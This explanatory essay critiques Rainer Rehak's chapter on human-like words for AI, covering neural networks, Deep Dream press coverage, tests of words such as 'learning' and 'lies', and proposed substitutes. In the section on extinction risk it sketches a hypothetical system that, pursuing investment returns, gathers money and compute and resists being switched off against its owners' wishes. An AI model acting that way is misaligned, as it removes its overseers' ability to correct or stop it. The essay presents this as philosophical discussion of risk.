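# Rainer Rehak's "The Language Labyrinth": a critique of the words used for AI

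## The chapter and its account of how AI terms come to mislead

*The Language Labyrinth* is a 2021 book chapter by Rainer Rehak, a researcher in Berlin, about the vocabulary of artificial intelligence (AI). Computer scientists say that a program learns, recognises, remembers or decides. Rehak argues that people outside the field take these words more literally than computer scientists mean them and so misjudge what the programs can do, which leads to bad decisions about the use of AI. Describing something non-human in terms of human traits or abilities is called anthropomorphism. Rehak wants much less of it in public talk about AI, and ends the chapter with a list of substitute words.

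*The Language Labyrinth* is chapter 6 (pages 87 to 102) of *AI for Everyone? Critical Perspectives*, a peer-reviewed collection edited by Pieter Verdegem and published by the University of Westminster Press in September 2021. *FIfF-Kommunikation*, the magazine of a German association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility (FIfF), reprinted it in issue 2/2022, and it has been on the preprint server arXiv since July 2023. Rehak calls it "a conceptual work" in the abstract. It reports no experiment or survey, so its argument depends on its examples and reasoning.

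Rehak studied computer science and philosophy in Berlin, Hong Kong and Beijing, and as a student worked for Wolfgang Coy, who held a chair for computing in education and society. According to his Weizenbaum Institute profile, he works at the institute on data protection, IT security and the limits of automation, has served as an expert witness for the German parliament and the Constitutional Court, and co-chairs FIfF. He has since completed a doctorate at the Technical University of Berlin, according to his Bits & Bäume profile (2026).

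### Weizenbaum and Dreyfus

The institute takes its name from Joseph Weizenbaum, who was born in Berlin in 1923, fled Nazi Germany at thirteen and became a computer scientist at MIT. He also helped to found FIfF with the computer scientist Christiane Floyd, as Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) recalls in *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that matched keywords in what a user typed and turned them into a psychotherapist's questions. Users confided in it, and Weizenbaum was startled by "how unequivocally they anthropomorphized it", a remark that appears in *The Limits of Computation*, an article on ELIZA in the Weizenbaum Institute's journal.

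Rehak cites Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) four times: on the myth that computation is superior to human reasoning, on the fact that a network never refuses to cooperate out of boredom, on the difference between behaviour and action, and on replacing "decision" with "calculation". Weizenbaum also complained about AI's vocabulary in a 1986 talk, excerpted with light editing in Zona-M's *Dear "Computer Professionals", this is for YOU* (2022). He accused the AI field of "an enormous affection for euphemism" and his colleagues of speaking too readily of systems that understand, see, decide and make judgments.

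Still, Weizenbaum and Rehak object to different things. Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions, sometimes even correct ones, but held that people ought not to give them the task. His objection is moral, so better vocabulary would not remove it. He even accepted the word "deciding" for what a computer does and reserved "choosing" for people, if Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason* is right. Rehak objects that officials hand sensitive tasks to a program because they mistakenly believe that it understands. Weizenbaum's argument would still apply to an official who knows what the program calculates and buys it because it costs less than a caseworker, but Rehak's would not.

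The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) attacked the optimism of early AI researchers, is a more distant predecessor. Rehak cites him once, after listing things computers can do, such as winning at chess and translating text, which Rehak sums up as finding optimal solutions to given problems. Like Dreyfus, Rehak believes that success at a set problem is poor evidence of thought.

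### How a neural network works

Before judging the words used for AI, Rehak briefly describes how an artificial neural network works. The smallest unit, the artificial neuron, takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal if the sum exceeds a threshold. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network with many layers between the first and the last is called "deep". In image recognition, the inputs are the colour values of the pixels, and the output is a probability for each object on a list that the designers fixed in advance.

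In an example with invented numbers, a neuron has inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and a threshold of 0.7. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which exceeds the threshold, so the neuron fires. If firing means "cat" but the picture shows a dog, a simple correction rule lowers each weight by a tenth of its input, to 0.5 and 0.35. The same picture now gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.675, which is below the threshold, so the neuron does not fire. This process is repeated over many labelled pictures until the weights stop changing. Computer scientists call the resulting network "trained", while Rehak calls it "configured".

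Rehak therefore describes networks as "simple programs with a very complex configuration file". The program multiplies, adds and compares, and fits into a few lines of code. The configuration file is the list of weights, which contains nearly everything that makes one network useful for finding cats and another for transcribing speech.

Rehak's comparison of artificial neural networks with the brain was out of date when it appeared. He gives the brain some 100 billion neurons with about 7,000 connections each, and artificial networks hundreds or thousands of neurons with tens or hundreds of connections each. But GPT-3, a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) that OpenAI released in 2020, already had 175 billion weights. By Rehak's figures, the brain has around 700 trillion connections, so the gap was still wide, but far narrower than he described. His argument relies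 on this gap. He accepts that the difference might be one of scale rather than principle, but says there is no sign of it changing soon.

### Narrow AI and AGI

Rehak divides AI into narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI systems do very specific tasks in narrowly defined contexts, such as calculating chess moves, enhancing smartphone pictures or ranking search results. They are tools, however powerful, and raise no questions of consciousness or agency (the capacity to act on one's own intentions). AGI would be a human-like intelligence with perception, agency, consciousness, intentions "and maybe even emotions". Rehak writes that it so far exists only in fiction, for example as HAL 9000 or Data from *Star Trek*, and none of the available methods seemed to him likely to lead to it. He complains that public debate mostly ignores such definitions. Even the Japanese government's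 2019 AI principles use "AI" for "highly complex information systems" in general.

Rehak's argument relies on this division between narrow and general AI. If every existing system is narrow, and narrow systems are tools by definition, then "agent" and "decides" can be ruled out without examining any particular system. But the division links the range of tasks a system covers to whether it has a mind, and a system could have a wide range without a mind. Many people define AGI by range alone. Rehak's scheme has no place for a chatbot that translates, writes software and answers legal questions, because its range is wide but doesn't establish whether it is conscious. His argument can still work, but it has to rely on the lack of evidence for intentions rather than on the narrowness of the task.

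### From jargon to public decisions

Rehak writes that "no harm is done" as long as AI specialists talk among themselves, since experts know which sense of a word is meant. Many sciences borrow words from ordinary speech. "Work" is a transfer of energy in physics and a purposeful activity in economics; "transparency" means invisibility in computer science and visibility in political science.

People inside the field have doubted that. In a 1976 essay, which O'Reilly's *And the Word Became Mechanical* discusses, the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote about his colleagues' "wishful mnemonics", such as naming a piece of code UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince himself or anyone else that it implemented some part of understanding. If McDermott was right, experts need the remedy as much as journalists do, and Rehak, who does not cite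 him, overlooks how the terms mislead researchers before they reach the public.

Rehak argues that AI terms come to mislead when they spread beyond the field. A loose comparison becomes a technical term, and outsiders who don't know its definition take it for an apt description. He blames careless science journalism, deliberate inaccuracy in public relations, exaggeration to win research funding, and a general inattention to context. He gives no figures, but later researchers do. In *AnthroScore*, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) measured anthropomorphism in sentences about a "system", a "model" or an "algorithm". They blanked out that phrase and used a language model to estimate how probable a human pronoun such as "she" was in the gap compared with "it". The score is the logarithm of the ratio, so at 0 both are equally probable, and at 1 the human pronoun is about 2.7 times as probable.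 A sentence in which a system "must decide" whether to admit or reject a job scores high. The researchers scored some 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics, and nearly 14,000 headlines of news articles that cited papers from that collection. The headlines scored much higher than the abstracts.

That fits the step from laboratory to newspaper, though headlines are probably livelier than abstracts on any subject, and scoring sentences doesn't measure what readers come to believe. The same research gives less support to the idea that jargon is safely contained among experts, because anthropomorphism in the abstracts had itself risen over the years. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) extended the count and found that the share of abstracts with anthropomorphic wording had risen from 5% to 11%. Among papers on language models, it was 48%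 by December 2024.

Misleading terms affect decisions about where to use AI because, Rehak argues, organisations adopt information technology more for its assumed functionality than for its actual technical properties. Someone who believes that a program can "understand" an issue or "interpret" facts will see little wrong with letting it decide on social benefits, teach children or judge court cases, and companies will be eager to sell it for these uses. Saying that a computer "acts" also blurs responsibility, because people have to answer for their acts and a computer acts only metaphorically. Weizenbaum made a similar point in 1972, in a line that *The Limits of Computation* reprints, when he wrote that "no human is any longer responsible" for what the machine says.

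In his closing remarks Rehak goes further, claiming that once decision-makers held such beliefs, "nothing would stand in the way" of these uses. That is too strong, because budgets, judges, data-protection law and reluctant staff can all stand in the way, and a false belief about understanding is only one reason an office might buy a system.

Rehak attributes the misleading language partly to belief and self-interest, as well as to accident. He calls public talk about AI "a playing field of interests and power". Some speakers use grand words because they believe them, such as the transhumanists, who hope to enhance human beings through technology. Others use them to sell products, and his example is Tesla's name "Autopilot" for a set of driving aids. This is hard to reconcile with his account of words that come to mislead through carelessness. Careful scientists and journalists can repair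 much of the damage if carelessness is the cause, but an appeal for care won't reach companies that choose words because they impress, and those companies have the most to gain. Rehak concedes that convinced believers won't adopt his vocabulary, but replies that they would at least be easy to spot.

### Deep Dream

The chapter follows Deep Dream along most of this route. Google engineers presented this technique for making pictures with an image classifier in June 2015. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) explains the method. The engineers fed a photograph or random noise into a working classifier, picked one of its layers, and altered the picture step by step to strengthen whatever that layer had detected. A cloud that looked a little like a bird looked more like one after each pass. The engineers wanted to see inside the network because they understood "surprisingly little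 of why certain models work and others don't", an admission that complicates Rehak's phrase "simple programs". When they generated dumbbells, the pictures included arms, perhaps because the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. Two weeks later, the same engineers released their code in *DeepDream* (2015), which gave the technique its lasting name.

Rehak cares about the wording, and some of the wording he reports is not in the June post.

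| Wording in Rehak's chapter | Google's post of June 2015 |
|---|---|
| "Inceptionism" | Present, as the name of the technique |
| "the network makes decisions" | Close: the final layer "essentially makes a decision on what the image shows" |
| it "searches" for qualities in pictures | Close: the first layer "maybe looks for edges or corners" |
| it "interprets" pictures | Present, several times |
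| it "learns like a child" | Absent; the engineers recall how "as children we enjoyed watching clouds" |
| "Inside an artificial brain" | Absent |

"Inside An Artificial Brain" is the title of a video by Johan Nordberg, an independent programmer, as Vice's *Dive into Deep Dream Infinity in These Trippy Music Videos* shows. The line about the child may come from another Google text, since Rehak mentions "additional texts". TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a Google tutorial, also has a child watching clouds, but there too the comparison is with seeing shapes, not learning. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, gave the name "Inception" to a network design for classifying images, and it was never the codename of Deep Dream.

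These slips do less harm than one might expect, because the post contains better examples than the ones Rehak picked. In it, one layer "talks to" the next, the network "thought" dumbbells looked a certain way, and the engineers' request to the network is "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" His charge that such texts "explain little" and presumably served marketing is less well supported. The June post describes a method in some detail, and the July post provides the code. As far as one can tell, the human words came from engineers trying to explain their work.

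The press coverage that followed largely fit Rehak's description. Mordvintsev and colleagues had put "answer" and "dreams" in quotation marks and described training as "gradually adjusting the network parameters". A month later, in *See the Fantastically Weird Images Google's Self-Evolving Software Made*, Luckerson (2015) wrote in TIME that the software "is able to learn in the same way a human brain does". The post supports neither that claim nor the term "self-evolving". Popular Science's *These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence's Dreams Look Like* presented the pictures as "completely original representations of a computer's mind". Rehak also warns that such language leads people to hope for insight into human thinking, and the title of The Conversation's *What the dog fish and camel bird can tell us about how our brains work* is an example. Google's engineers had encouraged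 this hope themselves with a closing remark about "the roots of the creative process in general".

Rehak writes that the misleading terms spread beyond newspapers into politicians' daily briefings, think-tank papers and dozens of management magazines, and became a basis for important decisions, but he cites none of these documents. His closest support is *This robot is probably more creative than you* (Stecher, 2017), an article on the website of the World Economic Forum, an organisation that brings together politicians and executives. The article introduced Deep Dream's pictures under a headline about a robot, although there was no robot. We can only guess whether any official read it, let alone acted on it.

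A counterexample comes from 2016, when the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked Nick Jennings, a professor of computer science, about the state of AI. He answered that specific AI existed "in very narrow niche areas" and that the general kind familiar from films was "an extremely long way away". The committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, kept his qualification, describing the capabilities of AI systems as "currently narrow and specific". Unlike the readers of a picture gallery, these politicians had a specialist to explain the distinction.

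## Testing whether a word misleads

Rehak treats each word in much the same way, though he never sets out a formal procedure for testing one. He describes what the word implies when people use it about each other, describes what the machine does, and concludes that outsiders will overlook the difference. The last step matters most, because nearly every borrowed word implies something that isn't true of the thing it names. For example, the name "computer mouse" misleads nobody, even though the device has little in common with the animal.

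| Word | What it implies of a person | What the machine does, in Rehak's account |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Gaining knowledge, alone or with others, with motives, teachers and a cultural background | Its weights change to fit sample data |
| Recognition | Attention, focus and context, and on some theories consciousness or emotion | It finds differences of brightness in a picture and works out the shape and class of an expected object |
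| Memory | Living through an event again, and changing the memory in the process | It retrieves exact copies of stored data |
| Action | Movement with an intention and a meaning behind it | It moves, like a robotic arm in a factory |
| Communication | Two parties who each know that the other chose the signs deliberately | It puts text on a screen or sound through a loudspeaker |
| Autonomy | Choosing one's own aims, and being able to drop them | It responds to inputs, and depends on people to program, repair and refuel it |

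Some of the six cases are stronger than others. For "learning", Rehak points out that a network never gets bored with its data and turns to another subject. That is probably true, but few software buyers expect it to. They are more likely to assume that the system keeps learning from the people who use it. A trained network's weights usually stay fixed in use, so correcting a chatbot will not by itself improve its later answers to other people. The term "self-learning", which Rehak considers even more misplaced than "learning", encourages this mistake.

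"Memory" is Rehak's weakest case. A hard disk returns exact copies of stored data, but a neural network mostly works differently, as he explains when he writes that its trained properties are distributed through its structure. A language model that produces a famous quotation with two words wrong resembles a person reconstructing a memory more than a computer opening a file. Here the word sounds too mechanical, and a layperson who thinks of computer memory as exact may trust the model too much.

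Rehak borrows philosophy's distinction between behaviour and action. Behaviour is observable movement, while action also involves intention, meaning and an understanding of the situation. Kicking a ball is an action, but a knee jerking under a doctor's hammer is only behaviour. The robotic arm's movement is also only behaviour, even if a person making the same movement would be acting.

Rehak's standard for "communication" is stricter still, because both parties must recognise each other as communicating. He grants that text on a screen can inform its reader. But text can also have meaning when no communication partner meant anything by it, and *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends a view of this kind for chatbots. So even if a chatbot doesn't communicate, its sentences may still have meaning.

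Rehak's most serious example concerns the word "autonomy". In 2018 a Tesla hit a parked police car in California after the driver had switched on Autopilot and stopped watching the road. Rehak believes very few people would have expected the car to drive by itself if Tesla had called the feature "assisted driving". That is plausible, but a single crash isn't enough to tell whether the driver became careless because of the name or because the car had steered well enough for long enough.

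### Chatbots that cannot lie

The chapter appeared before ChatGPT, but Rehak applied the same reasoning to chatbots in *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), a paper for a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. He argues that they "can neither lie nor con". A liar knows the truth and deliberately says something else, and a con artist knows who he is and pretends to be someone else. Rehak holds that a chatbot has no such knowledge and no motive, and that its design and data determine its output.

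Rehak denies that AI systems are agents on similar grounds. He thinks an agent must have its own intention, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative it could have taken, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He argues that AI systems get their goals from outside and run deterministically, and that ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question only because its developers built in random numbers. He is right about the random numbers, but this does little to show that AI systems aren't agents, because many philosophers think that people could be agents even if physics determined everything they did.

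At least one item on Rehak's list can be tested by experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), describes a network that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed. Rehak's flat denial that such systems represent anything internally is therefore too strong, though the experiment does not show that they can have a motive to deceive.

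Rehak sometimes pushes the test too far. He writes that language models, strictly speaking, cannot "make mistakes", because they only continue text according to the statistics of their data. Yet he complains of their errors on the same page. He can't avoid some such word, because a claimant who gets a false answer about her benefits needs a way to say what went wrong.

Rehak also rejects the label "general-purpose". He argues that a chatbot will respond to any prompt, but that it takes a lot of knowledge of the context to tell whether the response is useful, and that many responses are platitudes or fabrications. He says all existing systems, including large language models, "undoubtedly" belong in the narrow category.

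### Does it follow that extinction is not to be expected?

Rehak concludes that we should expect neither a good AI to save humanity nor "an uncontrollable, thus evil" superintelligence to wipe it out. He wants the public to discuss surveillance, exploitative data work, AI-generated fraud, military uses of AI and its use in welfare offices instead. He offers no separate argument for the forecast, so it has to rest on his earlier arguments that AI systems lack agency and that there is no reliable evidence that anyone can build AGI on current computers.

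AI's lack of agency, in Rehak's sense, doesn't support dismissing catastrophic risk. Arguments for that risk usually need a system that steers towards some outcome and finds ways around obstacles. A chess program does this on a small scale without wanting to win. Suppose a company sets a far more capable system the goal of maximising a fund's returns. More money, more computing power and not being switched off would help with that goal, as with almost any other, so a system that searches well for effective steps might find ones that secure them against its owners' wishes. The argument doesn't require the system to be evil or to have chosen its own goal.

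Rehak's own description of automated systems supplies the premise the argument needs. He writes that people set the goals and rules, and "then the system dynamically pursues the given tasks". Freire and colleagues call such a system an "agentic tool", meaning that it can pursue specified goals with some independence but without human-like intentions or moral responsibility. One can accept everything Rehak says about the word "agency" and still worry about what an agentic tool might do.

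None of this makes extinction likely. Someone who expects it also has to show that AI systems will become capable enough, that their goals will go wrong in a damaging enough way, and that people will fail to stop them. Rehak's doubts about AGI bear on the first claim, but they are a forecast about engineering, which an analysis of words can't settle. He does add that "issues of complexity and controllability" need attention.

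### Words that predict

The chess program also raises a more general difficulty for Rehak's test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used it to explain the intentional stance, treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because this is the best way to predict what it will do. As Freire and colleagues explain, it is often more practical to say that the program "wants" to protect its queen than to describe its code or circuits. If predictive value justifies a word, then a difference between how people and machines work internally is no reason to give the word up.

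Functionalist philosophers go a step further and define mental states by the role they play. On such a view, a state that stores information and combines with goals to guide behaviour may simply be a belief, whatever it is made of. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many accounts of belief and desire, several functionalist ones among them, imply that language agents can have both. (A language agent is a program built around a language model that can plan and carry out tasks.)

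In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well attributing beliefs to language models predicts what they do. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will score higher. Each model answered 16 prompts about every case, some with a probability and others with a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. The researchers inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

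Suppose the number for one patient is 0.25. A bet that gains four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points on average. A model with this belief should accept it. If the gain is only two points, the bet is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 points, and the model should decline. If a model reliably declined the first bet and accepted the second, we could not infer a sensible belief from its choices.

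For highly capable models, the inferred number put the remaining answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. The framing also affected them more, and they often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the same choice as a bet. So "believes" is a useful description of some language models but a poor one of others, and a test based on the word alone would miss that difference. Smolin and Wilder add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models really believe anything.

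In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever go much further, arguing that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs, desires, plans and actions. They leave consciousness aside and say that their argument doesn't presuppose functionalism. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers correctly. They infer most of its other mental states from this. Anything that reliably answers questions knows things, they argue, and whatever knows things also believes them. They add that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions bring goals.

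They also attack what they call the "Just an X" fallacy, in which sceptics go from a true description of the machinery to the claim that there is nothing more to say. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, similarly criticise those who call language models "just" next-word predictors without specifying which critical capacities are missing. This criticism only partly applies to Rehak. He says what he thinks is missing, such as intention and mutual recognition, but he often seems to think that describing the weights and sums is enough to show that these capacities are missing.

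The problem with Cappelen and Dever's argument is that its first step already contains the disputed word "understands". They defend this starting point at length, partly by noting that we credit other people with minds without examining their brains. But the users who confided in ELIZA also thought they were observing understanding. According to Freire and colleagues, Cappelen and Dever reply that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but survives with current chatbots. That difference is real, but as the review points out, better performance might also just strengthen the illusion.

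I think Rehak's best reply would concede that such words can be useful but deny that this proves much. Dennett's stance is a method of prediction, and Freire and colleagues insist that adopting it is not evidence of intention. Rehak is worried about what the listener concludes next, so the same word can be harmless for one person and harmful for another. An engineer who says that a program "wants" to protect its queen is only predicting a move. An official who hears that a program "understands" benefit claims may also expect it to notice an absurd result, or to tell someone when it is unsure.

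This suggests a better version of the test, which would separately check each conclusion a listener is likely to draw. "Believes", for instance, suggests a settled opinion, which language models often lack. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning had come first. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a change of context easily alters a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

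The word "lies" falls somewhere in between. If a model's other answers in the same conversation reliably point to one belief and it then asserts the opposite, calling the assertion a lie gives people useful information. Rehak's claim that AI "cannot lie" rules out this use by definition. But he is right that a false statement alone isn't a lie, and because a model takes on roles so easily, we need stronger evidence to say it lied than we would for a person.

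### The chapter's premises in 2026

Several of Rehak's claims describe the machines themselves, and these have become outdated much faster than his philosophy. His figures for the size of networks, which were too low even in 2021, allow for at most about ten million connections. The smallest model in Smolin and Wilder's tests, Gemma 3 4B, has about four billion weights, and Llama 3.1 70B, another open model (one whose weights anyone can download), has 70 billion. Size doesn't prove that a network has a mind, but Rehak inferred a "huge difference in functionality" between networks and brains from their difference in scale, and that inference now has much less support.

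He also wrote that a network would never "simply refuse to cooperate". Chatbots now routinely refuse requests. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic also let two versions of its chatbot Claude end conversations, as *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) explains. Claude is supposed to do this only as a last resort, when a user persists with abusive or harmful requests after repeated refusals, or when the user asks for it. In tests before the release, the company saw "a pattern of apparent distress" in Claude when users sought harmful content, and a tendency to end such conversations in simulations.

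Rehak could answer that he meant a refusal out of boredom or by free choice, and that Claude's refusals come from its training. Anthropic did set the conditions, directing Claude not to end a chat with someone who might be in immediate danger and letting the user start a new one straight away. But if every refusal counts as mere programming, no behaviour could ever contradict Rehak's claim, and we can't use it to predict what the system will do. If the claim was a prediction, it was wrong. People can use "Claude refuses" as a guide to what will appear on the screen, but it doesn't give them good reason to assume that a conscience is protecting them.

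The claim that all systems are narrow has held up worst. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 freelance projects from 23 categories of work, including architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 the figure was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also reports the same model's scores in software engineering, scientific research, business workflows and simulated robotics.

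A model that fails on most projects cannot replace a freelancer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. But these failures are evidence about the quality of the models' work, not its range. In 2025 Rehak illustrated narrowness with a chess program that cannot generate images and a cooling system that cannot choose music. A single model that works across so many fields is not narrow in that sense. A writer can call it general-purpose and still warn people that it is unreliable.

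Whether the chapter was also wrong to see no path to AGI depends on what AGI means. If it means range and skill, progress since 2021 has badly undermined the claim. Rehak complained in 2025 that people kept changing the milestone, from beating the world chess champion to generating text, but they changed it because machines kept reaching it. If AGI has to be conscious, as Rehak requires, scores on freelance work are little evidence that it is near. Freire and colleagues report surveys of philosophers and AI researchers on this question. Only about 3% of philosophers in 2020 accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious. The AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that a system with subjective experience existed was 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. So most experts agree with Rehak about the systems of those years, but far fewer do if he means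 that AI will never be conscious.

Rehak's conclusion about responsibility is stronger than his argument for it. In the chapter he reasons that AI systems are not autonomous and so cannot be responsible, and in 2025 he adds that anyone harmed by a chatbot's false statements should turn to the organisation that operates it. But the second claim doesn't depend on the first. An employer can be responsible for what a clerk does at work, even though the clerk has intentions. Even if Cappelen and Dever were right about ChatGPT's mind, companies would still choose what to build, where to deploy it and when to withdraw it, and could still be held responsible for those choices.

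## Choosing replacement words

Rehak says words for AI should be "as close as possible to the technical actualities", and he names three classes of words to avoid. The first contains technical terms whose everyday meaning goes far beyond the technical function, such as "recognition", "agent", "memory", "training" and even "language". The second contains human words that were never technical terms, such as "thinking", "deciding" and "remembering". The third contains words that mean something quite different in popular science, the media and science fiction, such as "android", "self-improving" and "autopilot".

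He then offers substitutes, to use "depending on context":

| Usual word | Rehak's substitute |
|---|---|
| Learning | Changing or improving the configuration |
| Remembering | Implicitly stored in the configuration |
| Recognition | Detection |
| Intelligent | Automated |
| Action | Movement or response |
| Decision, judgement | Calculation |
| Communication | Indication or signalling |
| Agency, autonomy | None: drop the word |

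Rehak thinks changing the whole terminology would be best, but calls this "unrealistic" because many of the words are fixed scientific terms. A researcher who stopped writing "machine learning" would make her papers hard to find. So he wants the substitutes used mainly where specialists communicate with people outside their field, as in interdisciplinary research, science journalism and political hearings. He also asks scientists to choose their words carefully in grant proposals, though he admits that proposals have to sound important and innovative. That may be his hardest request to follow, since an applicant who promises "automated calculation" competes with others who promise "intelligent decisions".

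The compromise leaves two vocabularies in use. A politician who hears "configuration" at a hearing will find only "learning" in the research papers, so a witness would do better to give both words and explain how they are related.

### Three sentences rewritten

With Rehak's substitutes, the made-up sentence "The system learns from past cases and decides who gets benefits" becomes "The system changes its configuration using past cases and calculates who gets benefits." The new version sounds less grand but may mislead more, because a reader could easily suppose that the program applies the legal formula for entitlement, as a tax calculator applies tax rates.

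The next step is to say what the program calculates: "For each new claim, the program uses past claims to calculate how likely a caseworker would have been to approve it." This wording makes clear that the program predicts what caseworkers would decide, which may differ from what the law requires.

The last step is to add the people involved: "The benefits office bought a program whose supplier set the weights automatically, using 50,000 past claims. The program estimates the chance that a caseworker would have approved each new claim, and the office rejects every claim below 30% without anyone reading it." With this wording, a rejected claimant knows whom to complain to, and a journalist can ask who chose 30% and whether the earlier caseworkers treated people fairly.

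Most of the gain comes from this last step, which Rehak's list doesn't require. Bender and Inie (2026) do require it in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, where they want writers to say who is using a model and what for. The think tank Brookings warns that human-like wording can weaken accountability by presenting an output as the system's "judgement". "Calculation" can have the same effect if nobody says who ordered the calculation and acted on it. The full rewrite also needs facts missing from the original sentence. If the office won't say who set the threshold, that refusal is worth reporting too.

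A second constructed example turns out worse: "The model refused to write the phishing email." Rehak's list has no substitute for "refuse". The closest is "response", which gives "The model's response did not contain a phishing email." That would also be true if the model had misread the request, or had tried to write the email and produced gibberish. Someone testing the model's safety needs to tell these cases apart. "The developer trained the model to decline such requests, and it output a text declining this one" restores the information and brings in the developer, but "decline" is just a politer word for "refuse". Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, a critique of human words in official definitions of AI agents, end up writing about a "refusal token" themselves. (A token is a word or fragment of text that a language model processes as a unit.)

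The made-up sentence "The model reasoned through the proof" has the same problem. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) explain in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that "reasoning" has a narrow technical sense, in which the model produces intermediate text before its final answer. Wei and colleagues, whose paper popularised this "chain of thought", left open whether the network was actually reasoning, but they put "Elicits Reasoning" in the title. LaCroix and colleagues call this use of a familiar word in a narrow technical sense "glosslighting". The word still suggests its familiar meaning, but the speaker can retreat to the technical one when challenged. They don't think glosslighting requires an intent to deceive.

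Replacing "reasoned" with its technical sense gives "The model output intermediate text and then a proof." This would also describe a model that printed three pages of filler and then copied a proof from its training data, but not one that works through the steps internally. Researchers have built models of the latter kind. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* describes a method that feeds a network's internal state back in as the next input without turning it into words. "Reasoned" implies that the steps support the conclusion, which is what matters about a proof. A writer who distrusts the word can state that directly: "The model output a proof in forty steps, and a proof checker confirmed that each one follows from those before it." This is better than either version, but a writer can use it only after checking the proof.

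### Trouble with the substitutes

"Changing configuration" is also misleading. To most people, configuring a program means choosing options from a menu. Rehak uses the word both for the designers' choices, such as the number of layers, and for the automatic adjustment of the weights. An official who hears that a supplier "configured" the program may assume that someone can find the setting that rejected a claimant and change it. Usually there is no such setting, because the information drawn from the data is spread across a great many weights. "Learning" at least conveys that nobody wrote the rules by hand. "Automatically adjusted to fit examples" conveys this too, without describing the program in human terms.

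Other substitutes have smaller flaws. "Automated" is so broad that it covers washing machines as well as chatbots. "Detection" suggests that the thing detected is there, so saying that a scanner "detects" a knife in a bag containing only an umbrella makes the scanner sound more reliable than it is.

Rehak breaks his own rule. He recommends "response" but puts "(re)acting" among the words to avoid, without explaining why a machine may respond but not react. He lists "training" as a misleading term, yet writes of "training cycles". He also writes that automated systems "act according to inputs and surroundings" in the same sentence where he denies that they decide. These slips don't refute the rule, but they show that it is hard to follow even for its author over sixteen pages, and a reporter on deadline will find it harder.

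Dropping "autonomy" altogether can also remove useful information. Osmond and Jego use the word in a plain technical sense, to mean that no human has to confirm anything between the model's output and the execution of a command. In an AI agent, ordinary software runs the model in a loop. It prompts the model, reads part of the output as a command (to send an email, say), carries out the command, adds the result to the next prompt and starts again, until some condition ends the loop. One product might only draft an email, while another that uses the same model sends it. The public needs to know which of these a product does, and a writer who just deletes "autonomous" hides the difference. The writer could instead say that the product "sends emails without anyone's approval", which would satisfy Rehak and keep the warning.

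### Other proposals

Drew McDermott's proposal to rename UNDERSTAND as G0034 was more radical than Rehak's because it replaced the word with a meaningless label. But McDermott was also more lenient in allowing an exception that Rehak's list does not include. Bender and Inie quote him as writing that a programmer who uses a name like UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", so a program could keep the name if someone showed that it implemented part of understanding.

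McDermott's idea would work well as a test for buyers. They could cross out "understands" in a sales brochure, write "does G0034", and ask the supplier for evidence that G0034 amounts to understanding. The label wouldn't work in a newspaper, because readers told that a hospital has bought G0034 wouldn't know what it had bought.

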